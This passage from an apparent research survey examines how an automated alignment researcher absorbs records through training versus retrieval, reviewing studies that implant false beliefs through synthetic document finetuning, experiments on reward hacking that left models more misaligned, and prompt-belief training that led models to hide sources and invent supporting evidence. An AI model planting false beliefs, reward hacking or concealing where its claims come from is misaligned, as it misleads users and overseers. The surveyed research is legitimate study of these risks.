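A model can combine a document only with the rest of its context and what it already knows. An agent that finds the paper on M but not the one on the sycophancy test can't work out that the test is misleading unless it learned about the test in training. If an agent has an independent 50% chance of finding each paper, it finds both only a quarter of the time.

Most of the experiments above remove this difficulty by giving the model the right documents. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues showed that a model could answer reverse questions about its training documents when the relevant one was in its context. This may help explain why Singh and colleagues found that retrieving passages from a model's training data was still useful. But the retrieval in *Latent learning* was artificial because it always supplied at least one relevant document, along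 with some irrelevant ones.

The model also has to learn how to use what it retrieves. When Lampinen and colleagues removed training examples that contained a fact and its reverse in the same document, the model answered only around 12% of reverse questions correctly with retrieval. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained a model on questions that it could answer only from an accompanying document. The model scored 24.6% on a test of learning from context, about the same as two other strong models, so recent models still have room to improve. The training raised its score on a test of understanding long texts from 62.6 to 69.8 but lowered its score on a test of factual recall from 20.9 to 18.7.

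Combining many facts can be hard for a model even when all of them are in context. Wang and Sun created arithmetic problems with about 400 to 6,500 facts each, in which the answer was three steps away from the known values. Their modified network, which learned the facts in training, outperformed o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the facts in context, and its lead grew with the number of facts. However, newer models may do much better, and ordinary transformers trained on the facts failed completely, so this is not evidence that training today's models on a literature would help them connect its findings.

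### Which research tasks suit each channel

Retrieval is better than training for diagnosing a problem from its symptoms. A search for "evasive answers" can return the paper that links them to M, whether the paper mentions M or the symptom first. The agent can then read the connection instead of having to recall it in reverse from memory. Retrieval is also better for working out what a few specific papers imply together, if the agent finds them all. A survey that discusses them together would help.

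Training is better suited to tasks where the agent has no reason to search. If the agent is about to use method M on a large model, its plan already names M, so it can recall the useful fact in the direction it learned it, from the method's name to the finding about it. The model must still have retained the record, which is doubtful for a minor paper. Training may also be better for picking up a tendency across hundreds of papers, although the evidence for this comes from much simpler patterns.

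For many tasks, an agent could use both memory and retrieval. It could list possible causes of evasive answers from memory and then look up each one, so that it checks them against actual documents rather than by the unreliable checking in Chaudhry and colleagues' experiment. Searching for the symptom itself could add causes the agent had not thought of.

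## Does a model believe a record more deeply when trained on it than when reading it?

Training can make a model hold a claim more firmly than reading does, at least when thousands of training documents repeat it. In the studies that show this, a model counts as believing a claim if it acts as though the claim were true in many different situations. In the main experiments, models that had only read a claim used it in related tasks about as readily as models trained on it, but gave it up much more easily when challenged. Giving it up was usually the right response, since almost all the claims were false.

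### How synthetic document finetuning works

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used SDF to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Their procedure would implant the false claim that method M works on large models as follows.

1. The researchers describe, in several paragraphs, a world in which M works on large models. The description includes evidence, an explanation and some consequences.
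2. A language model lists kinds of document that could exist in that world, such as papers, news articles and textbooks. It then thinks up specific documents of each kind, writes them and revises them.
3. The researchers add an equal number of ordinary web pages and put a marker at the start of each synthetic document.
4. They fine-tune the model to predict the text of all the documents, but not the marker.

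The web pages and the marker make the model less likely to bring up M in unrelated conversations.

For each claim, Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, at a cost of about $80. Models typically began to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Only a handful of real documents might discuss a minor alignment method, so synthetic document finetuning (SDF) shows what training can do under very favorable conditions.

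### Three tests of belief depth

One false claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A model could learn to repeat this without believing it, so Slocum and colleagues tested three things other than repetition.

**Use in distant inferences.** The model had to write code for a smart oven, recommend safety rules for a bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A hotter oven wears out sooner, so a model that believes the claim should give a different budget estimate even though the question doesn't mention baking temperatures.

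To test whether the model's belief in the claim would withstand challenge, the researchers told it that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns.

**Internal representation.** This test checked whether a probe classified the implanted claim as true. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and this one was trained to tell ordinary true statements from false ones.

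The researchers compared SDF with two other methods, prompting and mechanistic editing. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions at the start of the context) for each claim, and the researchers used the most effective one. Mechanistic editing directly changes selected parameters to replace one stored association, such as 350°F, with another.

| Test | Prompting | Mechanistic editing | SDF |
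|---|---|---|---|
| Model uses the claim in tasks and distant inferences | Usually | Rarely | Usually |
| Model keeps the claim when challenged | Often gives it up | Rarely | Usually |
| Ordinary probe classifies the claim as true | Usually | Less often | Usually |
| Probe trained to detect implanted falsehoods misses the claim | No | No | Only for the most plausible claims |

The first row is the most relevant to how an automated researcher chooses experiments, and there prompting did about as well as SDF. An agent that has just read that M fails on large models can probably apply this to a new experiment without being trained on it.

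Reasoning can help a model recall what it learned in training, but in one experiment it did little to help a model notice that what SDF had taught it was wrong. Slocum and colleagues had a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, think for up to about 1,200 tokens and look for contradictions. This had almost no effect on its beliefs, and the model changed sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

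The last row of the table comes from a harder test on a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true implanted facts. The probe detected most of the false ones but missed all the claims about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about recent events before it. Detecting a claim this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it, because the probe may have relied partly on quirks of the synthetic documents, which used words for surprise unusually often.

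Passing these tests doesn't fully establish belief either. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model with an SDF belief could still be playing a role, or could hold the belief only in some contexts. One of Slocum and colleagues' models used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticize a text about it.

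Implanting a belief also affects related beliefs unevenly. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts* reports that a 3-billion-parameter model changed related beliefs in the expected direction, but also changed beliefs that should have stayed the same. An 8-billion-parameter model mostly preserved the beliefs that should have stayed the same, but didn't always update the related ones.

### Which claims resist, and which documents persuade

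SDF worked least well on claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law or that arithmetic gives different results in different places. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model gave a claim before training predicted fairly well how deeply SDF implanted it (r² near 0.6 on most measures). Implanted beliefs were as strong or stronger in larger models, so greater capability may not protect a model from false training documents.

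The claim closest to alignment research was an invented theorem that all neural networks with more than 10,000 parameters converge to equivalent solutions. Slocum and colleagues grouped it with other plausible technical falsehoods, which SDF usually implanted successfully. Wrong alignment results would probably belong in the same category, since few of them contradict anything as basic as the law of gravity.

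One experiment tested what makes documents persuasive, starting with poor ones that contradicted one another, stated the claim vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents consistent or having them state the claim more directly raised belief substantially, while making them more realistic helped much less. Belief did not depend on whether the people and institutions in the documents were famous, fictional or missing. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests.

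Training on many kinds of document also made models much better at applying the claim in other contexts, though paraphrases of a single description were enough for them to answer direct questions about it. Lee and colleagues similarly found that rewriting papers in other genres helped models draw inferences from them.

Even when each document began with a warning that its purpose was to make models believe something false, belief fell only for the blatantly false claims. The models could recognize the warning when asked about it, but still learned the document's claim.

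These results are a concern for the training channel because good research records are often hedged and sometimes conflict with each other. If directness and consistency matter more than credibility, a model might learn more from ten confident blog posts about M than from one careful replication. An agent that reads the replication can at least see who ran it, on which models and with what caveats. But none of these experiments involved training a model on real alignment papers of differing quality.

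### Prompting is a weak form of reading

The comparison in *Believe It or Not* probably understates what retrieval can do. Slocum and colleagues presented the same description of a false claim to models in several ways. The description had the least effect on what models said when it was in the system prompt, and the most when it appeared to come from a web search the model had made as an agent, which is much closer to how an automated researcher finds a paper. This test used open-ended questions, so it doesn't show whether a model would still hold to a claim it found by searching after a long debate.

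Using both channels at once didn't reliably deepen belief. Adding the system prompt to a model that had already undergone SDF slightly increased its belief in some plausible claims but reduced its belief in the blatantly false ones. The prompt may have drawn attention to how implausible they were.

### An alignment belief that passed the tests

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) delivered a similar message about alignment through both channels. They studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Models that learn to reward hack can become misaligned in other ways, such as deceiving users. Developers can often prevent this broader misalignment by stating in the training prompt that hacking is acceptable for the task.

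Jose and Stastny generated about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with aligned behavior because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. After SDF on these documents, the model agreed with this view when asked, applied it to related questions and defended it in debates. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on coding problems with incorrect tests, which taught models to hack. They measured misalignment as an average of ten scores, where higher is worse.

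| How the model received the message | Misalignment after learning to hack |
|---|---|
| No message | 0.25–0.36 across five runs |
| In the prompt during reinforcement learning | About the same as models that never hacked |
| Through SDF beforehand | 0.37–0.55 across four runs |

The trained belief therefore passed the behavioral tests but did not have the same effect as the prompt. Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining had already linked reward hacking to misalignment and that SDF was too weak to break the link. In a second experiment, they used SDF to create a new link between reward hacking and consequentialist ethics (judging actions by their results). Models that then learned to hack gave more consequentialist answers.

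This is more direct evidence about alignment material than the cake experiment, but the documents argued for a view of reward hacking rather than reporting research results. Jose and Stastny also measured how the model changed in later training, not which experiments it chose. They tested one model in one environment and think more training or a better set of documents might work. Still, a model trained on records of M's failure could plausibly describe the failure correctly while keeping older associations that favor methods like M.

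### Training a model to believe its prompt

SDF normally requires a separate training run for each claim or set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would believe any fact placed in a tagged part of its prompt. They generated documents about thousands of false facts, put the relevant fact in the prompt before each document, and trained the model to write text in which that fact was true. They then tested it on facts it had never seen.

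The main measure was the belief rate, the share of responses that act on a fact from the prompt without mentioning the prompt as its source. For Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, the rate on simple questions was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The test facts were unseen in training but came from the same generator as the training facts. Rates were lower on facts from two public datasets.

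The belief was still weaker than an SDF belief when a user twice told the model that reliable sources contradicted the fact. The original model kept to the fact in 0.6% of conversations and the trained model in 47%. The trained model's rate rose to 55% after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for acting on the fact without citing the prompt. Models that had undergone SDF on the individual fact kept to it more often.

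Sutradhar and Roger also used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal activity into words. At each point, they counted how many of the top ten words were ones such as "false" and "wrong". Just after the tagged fact, the original model averaged 0.534 such words for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. The trained model averaged 0.013 and 0.010, so the internal sign of disbelief had nearly vanished. That was their goal, but an automated researcher needs to notice when a paper it reads is wrong.

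### When naming the source counts as failure

The original model may have used more of the facts than its belief rate of 0.09 suggests, because Sutradhar and Roger scored a response as a failure if the model wrote "the provided facts say" anywhere in its answer or reasoning, even if it went on to use the fact. In a separate test with 80 unseen facts, the original Qwen3-8B acted on the fact in 30% of its responses, but only 8% did so without citing the prompt. The gap was much larger for a trained Qwen3.6-27B, which acted on the fact in about 90% of its responses, but at most 20% did so without citing the prompt.

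The strict measure suits Sutradhar and Roger's study, which aims to test how models behave when they believe something false about their situation. A model that keeps referring to its prompt may only be playing along. But researchers normally cite their sources, and if an automated researcher writes "according to the paper on M" and then changes its experiment, the record has still influenced its choice.

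New research papers would probably score especially low on this measure. The trained models attributed facts to the prompt more often when the facts concerned events after their training cutoff. Before the extra reinforcement learning, they also cited the prompt more when it contained a news article or policy document instead of a single sentence. With these documents, Qwen3-8B's rate of using a fact without citing it fell from 0.77 to about 0.4. The papers an agent retrieves are usually long and often newer than the cutoff, so a low belief rate would be weak evidence that the agent hadn't used them.

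Teaching a model to stop citing its prompt also has drawbacks. Sutradhar and Roger warn that their reinforcement learning could teach a model to hide where a claim came from without making it believe the claim more deeply. The trained models also made up supporting evidence. Given a false claim about the boundary between the Earth's crust and mantle, one described a ten-year experiment that had supposedly confirmed it.

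SDF on single facts made the model more likely to treat invented things as real than training it to believe its prompt did. When asked about invented rivers, companies and prizes, the original model gave an average probability of 0.008 that they were real. The average was 0.116 for the model trained to believe its prompt and 0.343 after SDF. A similar effect in an automated researcher could make it more willing to accept citations to papers that don't exist.

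### Which kind of belief research needs

For most alignment records, an agent should use the claim and keep track of its source. If it remembers that the claim "M fails on large models" came from one paper, it can reopen the paper and find that the large models were all from one family. Attribution also prevents double counting. If a hundred agents read the same paper and each reports the claim as its own knowledge, a human reviewer could mistake this for a hundred findings. If someone later finds an error in the paper, the agents can work out which of their conclusions depended on that paper.

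Holding a claim without attribution is more useful for settled background knowledge. An agent designing a training run needs to know that too high a learning rate can make training unstable, and it would waste time looking up a source for every such fact. Training suits this kind of knowledge because it is widely documented, so the model is less likely to depend on a single mistaken record.

It is harder to say how firmly an agent should hold either kind of claim. An automated researcher should drop a well-supported result when a colleague produces a better experiment, but not when the colleague just asks "Are you sure?" The rebuttals in Sutradhar and Roger's test contained no evidence beyond a reference to unnamed sources. In Slocum and colleagues' debates, the other model gave arguments, and SDF models often invented ways to reconcile the false claim with those arguments. A more useful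 test for research would include both true and false records and score whether the agent changes its mind when the evidence warrants it.

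## Which prevails when a retrieved record contradicts what the model learned?

A language model usually follows a single clear document that contradicts its training, at least when answering a direct question. It gives its trained answer more often if it has already stated that answer, if other documents support it, if the fact is very well known, or if the instructions ask for the model's own knowledge. When writing code, models often adopt part of a new document and write the rest as they learned to in training. These findings come from experiments on general facts, expert knowledge and software libraries, so they apply to alignment records only by analogy.

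### Kinds of conflict and how researchers measure them

In 2024, Xu and colleagues sorted knowledge conflicts into three kinds. In a context-memory conflict, a document in context contradicts what the model learned in training. In an inter-context conflict, two documents in context contradict each other. In an intra-memory conflict, training has left the model with inconsistent beliefs, so it might recommend method M when asked one way and reject it when asked another. An automated researcher could face all three at once if it was trained on papers that disagree about M and then reads two more that also disagree.

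Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, measured context-memory conflicts in four steps.

1. They asked the model a question without any documents and had it write down its answer and the background supporting it.
2. They chose a contradicting answer and had ChatGPT write a passage in support of it.
3. They checked that each passage supported its answer, and that the model repeated its own answer after reading its own background. They discarded the cases that failed.
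4. They showed the model the contradicting passage, asked again, and classified the new answer as the trained one, the document's or uncertain.

The result is a memorization ratio:

M_R = f_m / (f_m + f_c)

In the ratio f_m/(f_m + f_c), f_m is the number of trained answers and f_c is the number taken from the document. Suppose 100 agents that learned in training that M works read a document reporting that it fails. If 15 still say it works, 80 say it fails and 5 are uncertain, the ratio is 15/(15 + 80), or about 0.16. A low ratio isn't always good, because the trained answer may be correct.

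### Why the early studies disagreed

Whether a model follows a retrieved passage that contradicts its training seems to depend on how the passage was written. In the first experiments, reported in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models ignored the edited passage about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues suspected that the editing caused this. If someone changes "Washington D.C." to "London" in a sentence about the US capital, the sentence may still mention the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answered Washington. When the researchers used passages written from scratch to support the wrong answer, models followed them about 96% of the time.

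Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, gave models 50 to 100 passages per question, and the models answered from memory less than 3.6% of the time. But when Xie and colleagues showed a model one passage supporting its trained answer and another contradicting it, the model tended to keep the trained answer.

Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that these studies don't really contradict one another, because they put models in different situations, or regimes.

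- **Single document.** The model reads one document and hasn't stated its own view. The quality of the document should matter most.
- **Competition.** The model's own answer is also in play, because the model has already given it or because other documents support it. The strength of the trained answer should matter most.
- **Instructed choice.** The task specifies which source to use, and this should largely settle the matter.

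Jeripity Venkata tested this by asking five models 450 questions, mostly about creative works, and giving them a one-sentence false answer to each, such as the wrong director for a film. A smaller test with 100 questions added instructions about which source to use. The table shows how often the models followed the false sentence.

| Model | Sentence alone | After the model gave its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
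|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

The last two columns leave out replies that gave neither answer. DeepSeek gave neither answer in 25.5% of its replies after committing, so it didn't keep its own answer in all of the remaining cases.

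Whether a model gives up an earlier answer also depends on how that answer appears in its context. GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time when the user's message told it what it had said before. The rate fell to 84.0% when the answer appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier turn. An automated researcher that starts a fresh session and reads its old conclusions in a memory file might therefore give them up more easily than one that reached them earlier in the same session.

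These rates probably overstate how easily a document displaces knowledge. Without a document, the models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly, so the false sentence often replaced a guess. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) used only expert-level questions that all five of its models answered correctly at least 80% of the time. The models still chose the document's answer in most cases, but the GPT and Claude models kept their own answers noticeably more often than the others.

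### Which conditions favor the document

In *Memory vs. Context*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) varied the quality of the document, which Jeripity Venkata's experiment did not do. They gave 31 open models text that contradicted facts such as national capitals, either in one sentence or in a coherent passage of about 120 tokens. Every model chose the contradicting answer more often with the passage than with the single sentence, by 1 to 57 percentage points (median 19). This supports the idea that better documents are more persuasive.

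However, some of the influences they found had nothing to do with quality. When they put an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells between the false claim and the question, one small model followed the claim 93% of the time, up from 29%. The same paragraph made some other models follow it less, by up to 39 points. The wording of the question had an even larger effect. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorized capital in a plain question-and-answer format, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name. These models were continuing raw text and had only ten tokens for an answer, so an agent that reasons at length may be less erratic.

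Repeating a claim in retrieved text also makes a model more likely to choose it. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, Pythia models of every size chose a false claim 85–97% of the time when it was stated twice. A search for M might return a paper, its abstract and a blog post about it, and an agent could easily count one experiment as three.

It is harder to assess what happens when retrieved documents conflict with each other. The framework treats this case the same as one where the model has already committed to an answer, but Jeripity Venkata tested only the second case. Xie and colleagues' result with mixed passages fits the framework, though they tested models from 2023.

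The strength of the trained answer clearly matters once a model has committed to it. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, Claude switched from its committed answer to the false one for 95.3% of the most obscure topics and 71.7% of the most famous. Under the framework, strength should matter little when the model sees only one document. That was true of four of the five models, but Llama 4 Maverick followed the lone sentence 94.7% of the time on obscure topics and only 72.0% on famous ones. The difference was far bigger for an older, smaller model, Llama 3 8B. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) gave it a single false statement about a national capital, which it followed 0.5% of the time, compared with 77% for false statements about Olympic gold medalists.

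How often a country is mentioned also doesn't reliably predict how strongly a model holds on to facts about it. Fouilhé and colleagues found that 17 of the 31 models held on to facts about frequently mentioned countries more often than facts about less mentioned ones, but the largest, Qwen3-32B, did not. They suggest that models trained on enough text may store even rare facts firmly. Larger models relied more on memory overall. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (2026) uses the term "prior dominance" for cases where a model relies on its memory instead of the retrieved evidence.

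Augenstein reports that models are hardest to persuade about facts that change over time or are disputed, and that these traits predict resistance better than popularity does. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but used mostly stable facts and measured instability by how often people had edited a topic's entry in the database Wikidata. Alignment findings are often disputed and soon revised, so if Augenstein's result applies to them, models may resist a new alignment paper more than the film questions suggest.

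### How the task changes the outcome

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, kept the facts the same and changed what the model had to do with them. They used questions with more than one defensible answer, found out which answer each model believed, and wrote passages that agreed with it, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. The tasks differed in the knowledge they required:

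- copying a sentence from the passage, which needs almost no knowledge
- answering from the passage alone
- answering from the model's own knowledge, with the passage as a distraction
- reporting both the passage's answer and the model's own
- answering from two passages that disagree

Contradictions between a passage and what a model had learned barely affected copying but lowered scores on tasks that required knowledge. When GPT-5.2 had to use its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. When it had to ignore its own beliefs and answer from the passage alone, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with a passage that matched those beliefs.

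Instructions appear weaker in these results than in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, where GPT-5.5 followed the document only 6.1% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. The two studies used different models and different materials. Jeripity Venkata used one invented sentence and warned the model that the document might contain errors, while Sun and colleagues used plausible passages from real sources, with answers that people defend. Conflicting alignment papers are more like the real passages, so an instruction to "use your own judgment" may be less effective at stopping an agent from deferring to them than Jeripity Venkata's result suggests.

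The task of reporting both answers is the closest to research, and Sun and colleagues compare it to combining background knowledge with a recently read paper. They also found that when GPT-4o graded answers against a reference answer, it sometimes marked a matching answer wrong because the answer contradicted what GPT-4o had learned. An AI reviewer that learned in training that M works could similarly reject an accurate report that M failed.

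### Outdated code as a model for outdated methods

A library function that developers have changed or removed is like a research method that later work has overturned. In both cases, the model was trained on many examples of the old version, and there is one new document with instructions to stop using it. The model also has to build something with the information, not just answer a quiz question.

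Bae and colleagues told Llama models that a Python function they had just used no longer existed, then asked for the program again. The 8-billion-parameter model still used the function in about 83% of cases. Naming a replacement that worked identically helped somewhat, but 52% of programs still used only the old function and another 14% used both. The researchers had invented these removals, and distrusting a claim that Python had dropped a basic function might be reasonable.

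In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 270 real changes to eight Python libraries, all made after the models' knowledge cutoffs. They asked the models for code that used each changed function. Some prompts had only a short description of the change, and others also had the full documentation.

| | Description only | Description and documentation |
|---|---|---|
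| Programs that used the update at least partly | 74.6% | 92.9% |
| Of those, programs that ran | 42.6% | 66.4% |
| Both (approximate product) | 32% | 62% |

The documentation nearly doubled the share of programs that both used the update and ran. Many models that used the update still got its details wrong. Functions that kept their purpose but changed their parameters were the hardest, and only 58% of programs using them ran, even with documentation. Ashik and colleagues think such small changes conflict most with what the models had learned.

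When the models were asked to reason and then check their own code against the documentation, about 74% of the programs that adopted the update ran, up from 66%. Old knowledge persisted in the 195 programs that still didn't adopt it. Of these, 42.1% ignored the update, 16.4% used only the old function and 12.3% mixed old and new. For functions with changed parameters, the most common failure was to use the right function but ignore the change.

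Not every failure was a knowledge conflict. Nearly half of the crashes were unrelated to the update, and some of the functions were new, so the models had no old version to use instead. The strongest model tested was GPT-4o mini. Current models would surely write better code, but it's less clear how much better they would be at giving up a familiar method.

The retrieved document can also be the older source. *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (2026) examines cases where the retrieved code comes from an old version of the same project and following it is a mistake.

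### Conflicts that the final answer doesn't reveal

Classifying answers as coming from training or from the document misses some effects of conflict. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,200 questions about 100 Wikipedia excerpts, then replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones while keeping the required reasoning the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. All nine models reasoned less accurately when the correct answer depended on the replaced details, but only 1.0–3.2% of their wrong answers on these reasoning questions matched the original fact.

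In most models, the trained knowledge therefore seems to have interfered without supplying the answer. Accuracy was lowest when the researchers replaced about half of the details, leaving familiar names alongside unfamiliar claims. A new paper about a well-known method has the same mixture. An agent could accept the paper's conclusion and still make mistakes when reasoning from it, and someone checking the agent's answer for the old belief would not find it.

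In Luo and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, models flagged the contradiction in only about a third of their responses. The most common failure was to adopt the document's claim without comment. Gemini and two open models noted the conflict in their reasoning more often than in the explanation they gave the user. Models that flagged a conflict were much more likely to keep their own answer, though flagging may not be the reason.

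Luo and colleagues also gave the models realistic writing tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet from a document containing a false claim. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the claim more often than the other models, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused more of the high-stakes tasks. Silently adopting a document's claim is a particular problem in research because a reviewer can't tell whether the agent weighed the evidence or copied it, and because one misleading document can affect many later steps of a long task.

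### One record against forty papers

Suppose a model's training data included forty papers recommending method M for reducing sycophancy, and the model now reads one later record reporting that M fails on large models.

If someone directly asks "Does M work on large models?" and the record is the only document in context, a recent model will very likely answer that M fails. On the most famous topics in Jeripity Venkata's test, Claude followed the document 98.7% of the time, but 71.7% of the time if it had first given its own answer. If those rates carried over, about 99 of 100 agents would accept the record, but only about 72 would if each had already argued for M in the same session. With forty papers, M is probably more like an obscure topic than a famous one, so the 72 could be closer to 95.

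The agent may also find the record easier to accept than a false claim about a film. If the forty papers tested M only on small models, their results and the new one can all be true. But the agent's search could also return several of the forty papers, and Xie and colleagues' results suggest that the agent would then be more likely to keep its original view.

Now suppose someone gives the agent an open-ended task, to design an experiment that reduces sycophancy in a large model, with the same record in context. There is much less evidence for this case, because none of these studies gave a model a contradicting research record and examined the experiment it designed. The request doesn't refer to the record, and the agent has to make many choices the record doesn't mention.

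The code studies suggest that the agent would often take the record into account but only partly change its plan. It might drop M in name but keep M's training data, or propose a small variant of M without addressing the reason M failed. It might also test the new method only on small models, as the forty papers did. The agent would have a harder task than the models in Ashik and colleagues' study, which were given documentation explaining exactly what to do instead. A record of failure may offer no alternative, as was the case for functions removed without replacements in Bae and colleagues' experiment.

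Having the agent check its finished plan against the record might help, as self-checking did for code. But a program that calls an outdated function often crashes within seconds, while an experiment built on an outdated method can run for days and produce results that look normal. Asking the agent whether M works would not reveal the problem, because it could answer correctly and still design the experiment around M.

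## Do trained priors steer what an automated researcher searches for?

Trained priors probably steer searches quite strongly. When search agents work on hard factual questions, more than half of their queries start from the model's guesses rather than from anything they have read. Models from different companies also share preferences about which papers to cite. The experiments used web questions, fictional documents and computer science papers, not alignment records.

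An agent can only follow a record that it finds, and it writes its own search queries. In the example where forty papers recommend method M and one later record reports its failure, the query "M fails on large models" would find that record immediately, but the agent would only type it if it already suspected a problem. Whether it suspects one can depend on its training data, so training can determine which records the agent retrieves.

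A prior can act at each of the four steps of retrieval. The agent may not search at all, because it is already confident that M works. If it does search, it may type "how to implement M" instead of "does M work at scale". It may see the record among the results but open something more familiar. If it reads the record, it may dismiss it as an outlier; this last case is a knowledge conflict.

### Deciding to search

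Some models are good at recognizing when they need to look something up. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave five commercial models 200 questions about widely known facts and 200 about news from after the models' cutoffs. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched on just 20% of the news questions, although it answered 38 of those 39 correctly. On most of the rest, it replied that it didn't have enough information.

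Whether models searched also depended on how the question was worded. About 58% of the news questions contained a clue such as a year or the word "recent". Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored models from −1 to 1, rewarding them for searching and answering correctly and penalizing them for not searching. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored about 0.84 on questions with a clue and less than 0.6 on questions without one. A task such as "design an experiment to reduce sycophancy in this model" contains no such clue.

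The models in this experiment had either learned the right answer in training or could not have learned it there. The agent in the example has an outdated answer. It would treat a question about M as one it can already answer, so it might be even less likely to search.

Agents may also fail to search even when they recognize the need. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that agents rarely stop querying a source after judging it useless, and describes earlier evidence of a similar gap between whether agents judge that they need a tool and whether they call it. Making the judgment explicit reduced that gap, so it might help to have an agent write down what it needs to look up before each experiment.

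### Where search terms come from

The most direct evidence comes from *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which examines whether search agents discover answers or mainly check their own guesses. The paper traces the key information in each query to where it first appeared. For every model examined, this was the model's own reasoning in more than half of the queries, and the share rose above 60% later in the search. When a search returned a document that supported the right answer, the agents used it within the next three rounds only 25–32% of the time.

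The researchers then removed every document that supported a right answer but left the search tool working. Without any tools, six models answered an average of 26.1% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. With the depleted search, the average fell to 6.2%. *LiveBrowseComp* treats this as a failure to search properly, but an agent that finds no support for a guess might reasonably drop it. The origin of the queries seems to be better evidence that a prior is steering the search.

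To see how agents search when memory can't help, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that depended on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. All 11 models answered fewer than 2% without searching. With search, they scored 14 to 36 percentage points lower on the new questions than on BrowseComp, an older test. People found the two sets about equally hard, solving 31% of the new questions and 30% of the old ones. The ranking of models also changed: GLM 5.1 beat DeepSeek v3.2 68.0% to 51.4% on BrowseComp but trailed it 33.9% to 37.6% on the new questions. A high score on an older search benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to how well an agent would find a new alignment record.

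*LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (2025) found that query expansion, in which a model adds related text to a query before the search engine runs it, can make retrieval much worse when the model knows little about the topic. The added text also tends to favor the most popular reading of an ambiguous query. Alignment researchers often give ordinary words a special meaning. For example, "sandbagging" means that a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test, and an agent that didn't know this could add words about floods to its query.

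Priors may also affect which period an agent searches. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) found that legal search agents were biased toward the time of their training cutoff. The paper's agent, trained with reinforcement learning, wrote 502 queries with explicit time references on one test set, while other agents built on the same model wrote 97 to 227. If an alignment agent has the same bias, it could search the literature as it stood at its cutoff and miss the later record about M.

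Agents can also take new search terms from documents they have already retrieved. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 14.44 million requests that agents sent to a public search service. On average, 54% of the new words in a follow-up query had appeared in earlier results. This doesn't contradict *LiveBrowseComp*, because a word can appear in the results without the agent having taken it from there. For example, pages about sycophancy contain many words that an agent would have typed anyway. Nearly half of the sessions had only one query, so no earlier result could have influenced it.

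Agents in the same logs seem to rarely broaden their searches. Ning and colleagues classified only 9% of follow-up queries as broader than the previous query, while 32% nearly repeated it. An agent that began with "M sycophancy" might have to search for "sycophancy fixes at scale" to learn that a whole family of methods has the same problem.

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) points out that a document that doesn't answer the question can still supply the term that makes the next query succeed. For example, a blog post praising M might mention "inverse scaling", the name for cases where larger models do worse, and a search for that term could lead to the record.

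### What a wrong hypothesis does to a search

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured separately whether an agent retrieves a document, opens it and follows it. They generated 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with 19–29 very short documents and a question with a known answer. Ten models could run keyword searches, which returned up to three results with short snippets, and could open documents in full. Xiao and Yu varied the order of the results, the agent's history of dead ends and the hypothesis it started with.

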